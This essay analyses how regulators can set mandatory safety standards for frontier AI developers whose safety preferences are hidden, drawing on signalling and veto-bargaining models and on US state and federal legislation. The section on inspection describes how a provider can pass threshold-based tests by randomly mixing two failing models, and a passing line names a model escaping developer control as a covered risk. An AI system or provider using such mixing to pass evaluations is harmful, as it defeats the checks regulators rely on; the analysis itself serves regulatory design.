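# Designing mandatory AI standards when a regulator cannot tell developer types apart

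## Why regulators must write rules without knowing how much developers care about safety

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that the United States has five to ten such companies and that producing a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. SB 53, the AI safety law that California enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier developer more precisely as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also took in more than $500 million in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

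SB 53 addresses the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, such as when a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. How strict a rule a regulator should write to prevent such harm depends partly on how strict a rule each company would accept and what it would do to avoid a stricter one. The companies know far more about this than the regulator does. Asking them is of limited help, because each company can predict how the regulator will use its answer and shape the answer accordingly.

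### What a safety standard requires

A standard here means a binding safety requirement, which in practice combines several duties. Before a new model is released, the developer or an outside evaluator tests whether it can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack, and whether its safeguards hold. A safety framework is a document in which the developer sets out which capabilities it would count as dangerous, how it looks for them and what it does if it finds them. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. In an incident report, the developer tells a public authority that something has gone wrong. SB 53 allows 15 days for this, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that breaks these duties faces a penalty of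 up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring the case.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) surveys. Illinois went further by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The duty to publish a framework has the widest support of all these requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites bills from Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three states' measures as signs of an emerging consensus.

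SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release. No federal statute did either in December 2026, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three federal bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

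It helps to represent the strictness of a standard with one number, x, where x = 0 means no binding rule and x = 1 means the rule the regulator would choose if nobody could object. This simplification loses a lot. Nobody could say whether SB 53 is a 0.3 or a 0.5, and a rule may require a lot of paperwork but little testing. But much of the disagreement between regulators and developers is about how strict a standard should be, and one number is enough to describe that.

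### Mandatory and voluntary rules

A rule is mandatory when the law requires it and someone can impose a penalty for breaking it. A voluntary commitment is a public safety promise that no law required when the company made it. For example, in September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a four-point White House plan on internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that President Trump called the plan "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In December the companies added deadlines, including hiring an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and having minimum internal standards in place a month later. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) noted that the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors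 have no deadline for finishing their work.

The line between voluntary and mandatory rules is blurred. Under SB 53, a large developer chooses much of what goes into its own framework, but the state can penalize it for breaking that framework. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, asked whether the federal government's "voluntary" review of new models before release was truly voluntary. A company that needs the government's goodwill may not feel free to decline.

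The major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but California's legislators turned to law because, they said, not all of them reported in a way that was "consistent and sufficient". Only some companies already did roughly what the legislators wanted, and one law had to cover them all.

### Three things a developer can keep to itself

In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules that include testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Whatever OpenAI's own reasons were, developers that differ widely in how much they care about safety could make the same request. For example, three hypothetical companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, might each tell a legislative committee that they support national testing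 rules but that the decision to release a model should stay with the developer.

Alder is hiding how strict a rule it wants. It agrees with the regulator about the dangers and could comply easily, but it cares more about reaching the market first than about harm to strangers, so it prefers a weak rule. Birch is hiding how hard it would be to comply. Its managers want safe models as much as the regulator does, but they have few safety staff and no secure test facility, and waiting for an official's approval would delay every release by months. Cedar is hiding its belief about the risks. It has the staff and the goodwill, but its managers think a catastrophe is so unlikely that delay would achieve almost nothing, and they don't advertise this because it would sound careless.

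A toy formula shows how tightly preference, cost and belief are tangled. Let h be the harm that a developer thinks a full-strength rule would prevent, and w the weight it gives to that harm. Suppose that a rule of strictness x is worth w·h·x to the developer, and that complying costs it c·x²/2. The strictness it likes best, which is its ideal point and goes by the letter v, is the one at which a little more strictness adds as much cost (c·x) as benefit (w·h):

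v = w·h / c

A developer's v falls from 0.45 to 0.2 if either w or h falls to four-ninths of its old value, or if c rises to 2.25 times its old value. Even a regulator who learned v exactly would not know which of the three had changed.

The reason behind a developer's v doesn't matter if the regulator can only propose an x and the developer can only accept or refuse it. A developer that can refuse a rule compares it with what would follow a refusal, and in this formula that comparison depends only on v. The reason matters once the regulator can do anything else. Access to a government test facility, or an extra year, would weaken Birch's objection, but Alder would take the help and keep objecting. Alarming test results may change Cedar's mind, but not Alder's, because Alder already believed what they show. Cedar should also accept a rule that blocks a release only after a failed test, since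 it expects to pass. Alder would oppose that rule because it expects to fail occasionally.

Cedar might also be right, in which case the regulator should change its position. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe considerable uncertainty and disagreement about the size and timing of frontier risks, and they think reducing that uncertainty and disagreement is arguably the chief task of a regulatory regime for now. An objection based on a belief about risk is partly evidence, which a regulator ignores if it treats the objection as mere reluctance.

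A developer's type is whatever it knows about itself that the regulator does not. The type could include w, h and c separately, but for many purposes v alone is enough. An extreme developer's ideal point is close to having no binding rule at all, and a moderate developer's is closer to the regulator's. Here, the moderate developer has v = 0.45 and the extreme one has v = 0.2. The regulator is at 1, so the moderate developer is moderate only in comparison with the extreme one.

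"Extreme" here means far from the regulator's position and is not a moral judgment. The value 1 marks what the regulator wants, which may be unwise. Cedar, whose view of the risks is honest and possibly correct, could be at 0.2. A company could be at 0.45 because it expects a moderate rule to hurt its smaller rivals.

### The vocabulary of hidden types

Private information is economists' term for knowledge that one party has and another lacks. The regulator still has a prior belief, which is the odds it gives to each type before the developer acts. An equilibrium is a stable outcome in which each party does the best it can given what the others do, and everyone's beliefs match how the others actually behave.

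Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is moderate, and then sees it publish a demanding safety framework. If moderate developers do this 80% of the time and extreme ones 20%, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives a new probability of 80%. If only moderate developers ever publish one, the probability rises to 100%. An equilibrium in which the types reveal themselves by acting differently is called separating. If both types always publish one, the probability stays at 50%, and the equilibrium is called pooling. All six companies that signed the White House plan signed the same text, so an observer cannot tell from the signatures alone which of them is the most committed.

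It matters who moves first. In signalling, the informed party does, and the other side draws conclusions from its action. In the standard version, described in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a Sender who knows its own type chooses a message, and a Receiver forms a belief about which types might have sent it and picks the best action given that belief. For any message that some type actually sends, the Receiver must form this belief by Bayes' rule. When all types want to leave the same impression, a signal separates them only if a pretender would lose more by sending it than it would gain from the pretence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies this reasoning to states that compete over powerful AI, where one state privately knows whether it would use a decisive advantage to violate the other's sovereignty. The costly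 signals in its four games range from tying one's own hands to spending unrecoverable resources. Applying those results to a company and its regulator is an inference.

In screening, the uninformed party moves first and designs the options so that different types choose differently. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) develop such a scheme for AI in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. The regulator charges each provider a fee to enter the market and offers licences whose value depends on how its model performs in tests. The terms are set so that a provider with a non-compliant model cannot expect to earn back the fee and stays away, while one with a compliant model can expect a profit and enters. The regulator does not have to ask providers which kind they are. However, Singh and colleagues use "type" to mean the pattern of test evidence that a provider's model generates, not the strictness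 the provider would like.

### Why inspection does not remove the problem

A regulator that lacks information might inspect the models, but this works only up to a point. Singh and colleagues stress that a verdict on a model rests on a finite sample, so a model that fails on one draw of test questions may pass on the next. Providers can also exploit the way a requirement is written. The paper's main theorem is that a scheme can exclude every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one if and only if the non-compliant patterns of evidence form a closed, convex set. Convexity means that any random mixture of failing models must also count as failing. Checklists usually break this condition. Suppose the rule allows at most 10% errors on each of two tests. One model errs on 4% of the first test and 14% of the second, another on 14% and 4%, and both fail. A provider that sends each query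 to one or the other at random averages 9% on both tests and passes without improving either model. The regulator can exclude all such mixtures only by also turning away some compliant providers.

Regulators can gradually reduce those difficulties with measuring how a model behaves. It is harder to find out how a company will behave. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of models cannot by themselves verify a developer's safety claims, because risk also arises from computing hardware and from the way the company makes decisions. They want auditors to read governance records, see how the company allocates computing power and interview its staff. They also grade audits on four levels, according to how much confidence each audit deserves. The lowest level matches the best current practice. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company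 only at the highest level, and the top two levels are, in their judgment, not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They also warn that even a sound finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

Even a perfect audit would show only how a company behaves now, and the regulator wants to know whether it will hold back a model when a rival has just released a better one. Insiders have been doubtful. In a June 2024 open letter, which the California State Assembly quoted in its analysis of an earlier AI bill, current and former OpenAI employees wrote of "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and did not believe that special corporate structures would change them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likewise attributes a mismatch between short-term pressure and long-term safety to fierce competition for market dominance.

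The opinion piece *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave up a safety guarantee for new model releases, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that OpenAI cut the time it spent on testing before deployment. Thomas concludes that competition left Anthropic no choice. That may be right, but a company that had always cared less about safety than it claimed would have done the same thing and could have given the same explanation. An auditor who visited while the guarantee was in force could have confirmed that it was in force, but would have learned very little about how long it would last.

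In models of private information, a developer is assumed to know its own type. But a company's leaders may not know what they will do until a rival forces them to choose. If they don't, an inspector cannot learn it from them either, even with full access and honest answers.

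## How AI developers can block or escape a mandatory standard

Veto bargaining is a model in which one party proposes a policy and another either accepts it or leaves the existing situation in place. Political economists use it where someone has a formal right to say no, as a US president does with a bill. AI developers have no such right over a mandatory standard and must obey it once a legislature passes it, so it may seem odd to analyse the standard with this model.

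Developers have partial substitutes for a veto. They can lobby against a rule before anyone adopts it, challenge it in court afterwards, keep a product out of the place where the rule applies, or break the rule and accept the consequences. Each of these is costly and may fail, but they still limit what a regulator can achieve.

In the toy formula, if the cost factor c is 1 for every developer, a rule of strictness x is worth v·x − x²/2 to a developer after costs. A full-strength rule (x = 1) then leaves the extreme developer 0.3 worse off than no rule, and the moderate one only 0.05 worse off. If refusal were free and always worked, the extreme developer would refuse any rule stricter than 0.4, because its costs would exceed its benefits. Suppose instead that a campaign against the rule costs 0.05 and has an even chance of blocking it. The extreme developer fights only if half of its loss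 from the rule is more than 0.05, which happens once x passes about 0.69. The moderate developer never fights. These numbers are invented, but in general, the more refusal costs and the less often it works, the stricter the rule a regulator can pass without a fight. The regulator could also propose the full-strength rule and accept the risk that a campaign blocks it.

### What each form of refusal is worth

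Lobbying before adoption is the strongest of the four methods, at least in the United States. It costs little compared with complying, and a bill has to get past many people, any one of whom may be persuadable. Because the wording is still open at this stage, a developer that cannot stop a bill can often get parts of it removed.

A developer that loses in the legislature can still sue, though litigation is slower. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit in which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. That law covers biased decisions in areas such as hiring, not catastrophes, so the case is weak evidence of how a court would treat a frontier safety law. But it shows that a developer can gain a powerful ally after a law passes. Suing can be worthwhile even for a company that expects to lose, if a judge suspends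 the rule during the case.

Leaving the market is a weak threat in the US, because California is too large a market to abandon and a federal law would apply across the country. Companies have used the threat more in Europe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. Meta did withhold a model from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. Withholding a dangerous model is also an odd way to resist a safety rule, because it gives California part of what it wanted, although a pathogen designed with the model's help elsewhere could still spread there.

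A developer's last option is to break the rule or obey it only on paper. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million, only 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. A company that saw a one-in-four chance of being caught would face an expected fine of at most $250,000, far less than a delayed release might cost it. Bad publicity may deter it more than the fine does. A developer may not need to break the rule, though. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the state laws require developers to publish safety frameworks but don't guarantee that the frameworks are adequate. A developer can therefore comply by writing a weak framework and following it.

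### California tries twice

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, was the first serious American attempt at a binding rule for frontier models. It would have required developers to safety-test models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice, 2024, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Developers would also have had to keep the ability to switch off models under their control and submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm (Los Angeles Times, 2024, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*).

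California's SB 1047 was already weaker than its first version when Governor Newsom vetoed it. Its sponsors had planned a new state department, the Frontier Model Division, to enforce the rules, but they replaced it with a Board of Frontier Models before a committee vote, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

Developers disagreed about the amended bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic, which had asked for amendments and got many of them, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Musk said that California should probably pass the bill. Brice describes the industry's effort as an intense lobbying campaign to defeat it.

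Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objects that the bill regulated models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. It also objects that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, even if nobody was using it somewhere risky, and that the bill did not rest on enough evidence about where the technology was heading. None of these reasons concerns what developers would tolerate. Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The message also mentions that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California.

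A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which makes these reasons hard to take entirely at face value. SB 53 also selects models by size, so if ignoring small models was the decisive flaw in SB 1047, the new law has it too. It keeps SB 1047's threshold for computing operations, drops the one for cost, and adds a revenue threshold for its heavier duties. But SB 53 requires less of developers. It omits the duty to be able to shut a model down, the special liability for harm, and the new board. Large developers still have to publish an account of how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, as they would have under SB 1047.

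Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked the governor to treat a company as compliant if it had already joined a comparable federal or European arrangement, such as the EU's Code of Practice. All of this is consistent with the state having looked for a rule that reluctant developers would stop fighting. It is also consistent with Newsom's own account, since an expert group he convened after the veto had recommended starting with transparency.

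### The other states, and Washington's attempt to stop them

Something similar happened in New York. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December in exchange for amendments that removed the bar on release and brought the rest close to California's law. The maximum fine under the amended law is $3 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

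The same comparison shows that some states chose stricter rules than the mildest law available. New York and Illinois require developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days, and Illinois also requires independent audits. Virginia weakened its bill, SB 384, before passing it. Early versions would have set up a licensing system for private auditors, but the final version only tells a commission to study the idea.

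Developers that disliked this growing set of laws could also try to get the federal government to override them. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which its supporters cut to five years as a compromise. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. A defeat that large shows that AI companies did not have a veto over state rules.

In December 2025 President Trump tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. He issued an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge the laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one did not stop states from legislating on frontier safety. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois enacted its law in 2026. The order has affected litigation more concretely, as in the Colorado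 case, where the government's support makes a company's lawsuit cheaper and more likely to succeed.

### The order that Trump signed on the second attempt

In May 2026 the same administration started to consider checking new models itself. Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* attributes the change to new models with strong hacking abilities, among them Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had held back from general release for that reason. The government already had access to some models through voluntary testing agreements that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*).

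Trump planned to sign an AI executive order on 21 May, and the White House had invited AI executives to watch. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks campaigned against it the night before, and Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump cancelled the ceremony, saying he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China.

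He signed a revised version twelve days later. The draft would have let developers give the government access to a powerful model for up to 90 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The signed order cut that to 30. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a client memo from the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials had wanted 14. On that one number, they got nearly four-fifths of the reduction they wanted.

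They did less well on everything else. The government still uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covers, and the director of the National Security Agency has the final say. The government also still helps choose which partners get early access. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR, concluded that Sacks had won the battle by delaying the order but "lost the war", which may overstate the defeat because the rejected draft was voluntary too. Both texts rule out any mandatory licence or advance approval, although some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines.

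The arrangement may not be fully voluntary in practice. ARI writes that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, developers kept a mandatory rule out of the text but now face an unwritten one, which is harder to predict or challenge.

### Congress and the companies' own plans

Two days after Trump signed the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have made most of the duties in the three state laws federal, with outside audits every six months. In exchange, it would have suspended for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Roll Call (2026) reported that this wording would also have covered a California law on disclosing training data. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill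 Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats opposed the draft within hours, and that labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. They objected that it took too much away from the states.

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft, and three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The new version was stricter in important respects, which suggests that developers were not the ones blocking the draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes duties that grow with a company's size. Large developers would have to publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements and have their compliance audited every year. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development, would also have to give a licensed outside body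 continuous access so that it can judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting the full 45 days could cost $450 million. For a company with $5 billion in yearly revenue, that is 9% of revenue, too much to treat as a minor business expense. Wilful defiance would also be a crime.

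However, the same section gives developers some protection. They could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and then go to court. Federal officials could also restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through this section. A company tired of the informal delays ARI describes might accept a stricter law to avoid them.

The sponsors also narrowed the bill's effect on state law. It would still block new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, a category that covers the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but it would leave more other state laws in place than before. Press releases collected by Capitol Releases show that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the July bill. A policy director at AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, praised the "narrower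 preemption and strong auditing provisions".

At the start of December, Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Two days after Stan's report, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer urged House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text still to come (Targeted News Service).

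ARI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. OpenAI's public position has changed the most. In March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, combined with a voluntary partnership between companies and the government. By September 2026 it was asking Congress for mandatory rules. In 2025 Google also asked for federal law to override state rules. Anthropic focused that year on proposing mandatory transparency, under which the largest developers would publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and it supported California's law before any federal one existed.

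A company's support for a federal law does not show how strict a law it wants, because the state laws stay in place if Congress does nothing. In veto-bargaining terms, the reversion point has risen above zero, so even an extreme developer may prefer a moderately strict federal rule to three state laws and the prospect of more. A company's willingness to accept a federal rule that left the states free to go further would reveal more. ARI's own blueprint leaves them free to do so. It would also have government examiners judge whether each framework is adequate, and would forbid the regulator from ever lowering the margin of safety.

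### Did the least willing developer set the terms?

If the veto model is right, a regulator that wants one rule for all developers and must avoid a fight will end up near the strictest rule that the least willing developer would accept. Much of the record fits this prediction. California and New York both dropped the requirements that would have constrained a release and kept the paperwork requirements, and Trump cut a 90-day period to 30 days. SB 53 mostly requires what several major developers were already doing voluntarily.

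But this argument can easily become circular. Nobody has observed the strictest rule that Meta or xAI would accept, and if we infer it from the laws that passed, the theory will fit whatever happened. It isn't even clear which developer is the least willing. Musk supported SB 1047, which was mandatory and fairly demanding, but two years later he reportedly helped delay a voluntary order. Either his preferred level of strictness had changed or he was objecting to something other than strictness. A model that gives each developer one fixed v cannot distinguish these possibilities.

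Several other explanations predict much the same rules. One is ideology, since the Trump administration revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day and might have refused mandatory licensing without hearing from any company. Sacks, who reportedly did as much as anyone to stop the May draft, was not an AI developer. Another is competition with China, the reason Trump gave in public. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also presents the signed order as a way to keep America's lead in AI. Companies have an interest in promoting that argument, so it is hard to separate from lobbying, but a politician can sincerely believe it.

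Federalism explains some things that the veto model cannot. Senators from both parties refused to stop their own states from legislating, whatever the companies wanted, and the fight over the Great American AI Act was largely about which level of government should write the rules. The best evidence against a simple developer veto is that OpenAI was asking for mandatory federal rules by September 2026, yet Congress still had not passed any by December. If the companies' refusal had been the main obstacle, a leading developer's support should have made more difference. This evidence isn't decisive, because other developers may still be resisting in private.

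Developers seem to have had a lot of influence over how strict each rule was, but much less over whether there would be one. They shortened the list of duties in California and New York, and the federal review window. But three states still legislated, and the federal bill became tougher.

### When developers lose their veto

The simplest model of veto bargaining has one proposer and one party that can refuse, but many parties can block an American AI bill. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls anyone whose agreement a change requires a veto player. For a federal bill, these include both chambers, the committees that control what reaches a vote, and usually the president. Developers mostly act through these veto players. A committee chair who dislikes a rule's effect on state law can block it even if every developer would accept it, and a rule that an extreme developer hates can pass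 if that developer's allies in office have other priorities. So even a regulator that knew every developer's type could not tell from that alone which rules can pass.

The developers' power also depends on public attention. American drug law is the standard example. A bill to strengthen it had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In 1937, a company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Congress passed the bill the next year, after adding a requirement that manufacturers show a new drug is safe before selling it. The industry's preferences had probably changed little, but it had become too politically risky for politicians to act on them.

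Mythos had a similar but milder effect on the AI rules of 2026. After seeing what the model could do, an administration that had spent a year opposing AI regulation began to plan government access to new models, before anyone had used Mythos to cause a disaster. Developers may therefore be unable to block a rule that they could have blocked a month earlier, and a developer that expects this has a reason to accept a moderate standard while it can still influence the wording.

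## Setting one standard: what moderate and extreme developers will both accept

A developer has only limited power to refuse a standard and faces penalties for using it, but the regulator's problem is easier to solve if we assume that refusal always succeeds and carries no penalty. The regulator then only has to decide how strict a standard to propose to a company that might be moderate or extreme. Political scientists have a model for this choice that was first developed to study school budgets.

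### A model from school budgets

In many American school districts, officials propose a budget and residents vote on it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, asked how much spending officials could get voters to approve if nobody else could propose an alternative. Their model assumes that officials want to spend as much as possible, and that each voter has a favourite level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is from that level. If the proposal doesn't win a majority, spending goes to a fall-back level that the law sets in advance, such as zero or last year's budget.

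How much officials can get voters to approve depends heavily on the fall-back. Suppose a typical voter would like to spend $8 million. If rejection means that the schools close, that voter may approve $15 million. If rejection means keeping last year's $7 million, the officials can't get much more than $9 million. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters can be better off when officials may raise some tax without asking them, because the schools then stay open even if voters reject the proposal, and officials can't use the threat of closure to win a larger budget.

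A change in Oregon's school funding rules later provided a test of the theory. Before 1987, the fall-back for school districts was often zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed them at least the previous year's spending. *The twilight of the setter?*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that this sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the consequences of rejecting a budget. The result is what the theory predicts, though two of the three researchers had proposed the theory themselves.

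Applied to AI, the regulator takes the officials' place and the developer takes the voters'. Nobody seems to have published a veto-bargaining model of AI developers, so this application is an inference, and it has weak points. The threat of having no rule only works on a developer that would rather have some rule than none. A developer might prefer a rule because it worries that a rival's accident would damage the whole industry, or because it finds being careful alone too expensive.

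The regulator must also be the one who proposes the standard, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published plans for federal legislation. A company that proposes a law usually knows more about it than the legislators do. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) shows that this advantage can block policies that would benefit both sides, though it doesn't discuss AI. In one example, the proposer picks from eight possible policies, and the other side can judge the chosen one only a quarter of the time. The proposer offers something good for both sides in about 84% of cases, but the other side accepts in only 34% because it suspects a trick.

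### What each type will accept

Let the reversion point be 0, so that there is no binding rule if the proposal fails. A developer with ideal point v loses (x − v)² under a standard of strictness x. If it refuses, strictness is 0 and it loses v². It therefore accepts when

(x − v)² ≤ v²

Multiplying out the left side and cancelling v² leaves x² − 2vx ≤ 0. Since x is positive, dividing by it gives

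x ≤ 2v

A developer whose ideal standard is v accepts any standard up to 2v, because 2v is as far above its ideal as having no rule is below it. The earlier toy formula, in which a standard x is worth v·x − x²/2, gives the same limit.

A developer whose v is 0.5 or more accepts the full-strength rule, so the regulator can propose what it wants. If v is 0 or less, the developer refuses every positive standard. A developer with a v of 0 puts no weight on the harm, and one with a negative v might want the law to remove duties it already has, such as liability for accidents. The two developers in the running example fall in between. The moderate one (v = 0.45) accepts standards up to 0.9, and the extreme one (v = 0.2) accepts standards up to 0.4. At exactly 0.9 the moderate developer is indifferent, and by the usual convention it accepts.

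A regulator that knew which type of developer it faced would ask for 0.9 or 0.4 accordingly, and the developer would always accept. Refusals are therefore a poor measure of power, as Cameron and McCarty (2004) point out in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*. For example, New York State holds about 750 school budget votes a year, and Evdokimov (2022), in *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining*, reports that voters rejected between 0.7% and 2.4% of them in the years 2015 to 2019. The voters may still have power, because officials may have cut their budgets beforehand to whatever would pass. Similarly, if an AI safety law passes without a fight, developers may have had no influence over it, or so much that nobody proposed anything they would have fought.

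### The pooled standard or the gamble

Now suppose the regulator doesn't know the developer's type, and let p be the chance that the developer is moderate. The regulator can propose the pooled standard of 0.4, which both types accept, or a strict standard of 0.9, which only the moderate type accepts. Anything in between, such as 0.6, is worse for the regulator than 0.9, because the extreme developer would still refuse it and the moderate one would have accepted a stricter standard.

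If every extra bit of strictness is worth the same to the regulator, the pooled standard is worth 0.4 for certain. The strict one is worth 0.9p on average. The regulator should gamble when

0.9p > 0.4, which means p > 4/9, or about 0.44

Cameron and McCarty derive the same cut-off for a Congress that doesn't know whether the president is moderate or extreme. Congress gambles if the chance of an extreme president is below (m − e)/(m − q), where m and e are the moderate and extreme presidents' ideal points and q is the reversion point. With the numbers here, that is 0.25/0.45, or 5/9, which is equivalent to the chance of a moderate president being above 4/9.

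They also predict more vetoes when the two sides want very different things. A regulator whose own ideal was only 0.5 would gain just 0.1 by going beyond the pooled standard, so it would gamble only if p were above 0.8. A regulator that wants the full-strength rule gambles at much lower values of p and therefore fails more often. At p = 0.5 it is right to gamble, since 0.45 is more than 0.4, but it ends up with no law half the time. So a failed bill does not prove that its sponsors misjudged the industry.

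CSIS found that, up to June 2026, the most pro-regulatory US state proposals had made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. We would see this pattern if some legislators had risked proposing a stricter standard and failed, while others had proposed the pooled standard from the start. Ordinary legislative caution would also produce it, whether or not developers had any influence.

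The pooled standard of 0.4 is only 0.05 below the moderate developer's ideal point, so that developer's loss falls from 0.2025 with no rule to 0.0025. If the regulator knew this developer was moderate, it would set the standard at 0.9, leaving the developer no better off than with no rule. The moderate developer's gain under the pooled standard is an information rent, which it gets only because the regulator doesn't know its type. The extreme developer gets no rent, because a standard of 0.4 is exactly as bad for it as no rule. The more safety-minded developer therefore gains when the regulator sets a standard that the less safety-minded one will accept, which gives it a reason to sound extreme.

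The strict standard may also be too demanding. It leaves the moderate developer with no gain from accepting, and people often refuse such offers. In the ultimatum game, a laboratory experiment, one person proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Cameron and McCarty note that people sometimes turn down stingy offers that they would accept if they cared only about money. They warn that this game differs from veto bargaining, which hardly anyone had tested in the laboratory when they wrote. Still, a cautious regulator could ask for 0.8 instead of 0.9 to give the moderate developer a clear reason to accept. It would then gamble only if p were above 0.5.

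Assuming only two types is also a simplification. Suppose instead that v is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5. The strictest rule a developer accepts, 2v, is then uniform between 0 and 1, so a standard x passes with probability 1 − x and has an average value of x(1 − x). That value is highest at x = 0.5, which half of all developers would refuse. In this version, any positive standard might be refused. The pooled standard exists only if the regulator can be sure that even the most reluctant developer wants some regulation.

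### How bad it is to end up with nothing

So far, a regulator that ends up with nothing feels no disappointment beyond the payoff it loses. If it chooses the strict standard over the pooled one, it risks losing 0.4 for a chance to gain an extra 0.5, which is a good bet at even odds.

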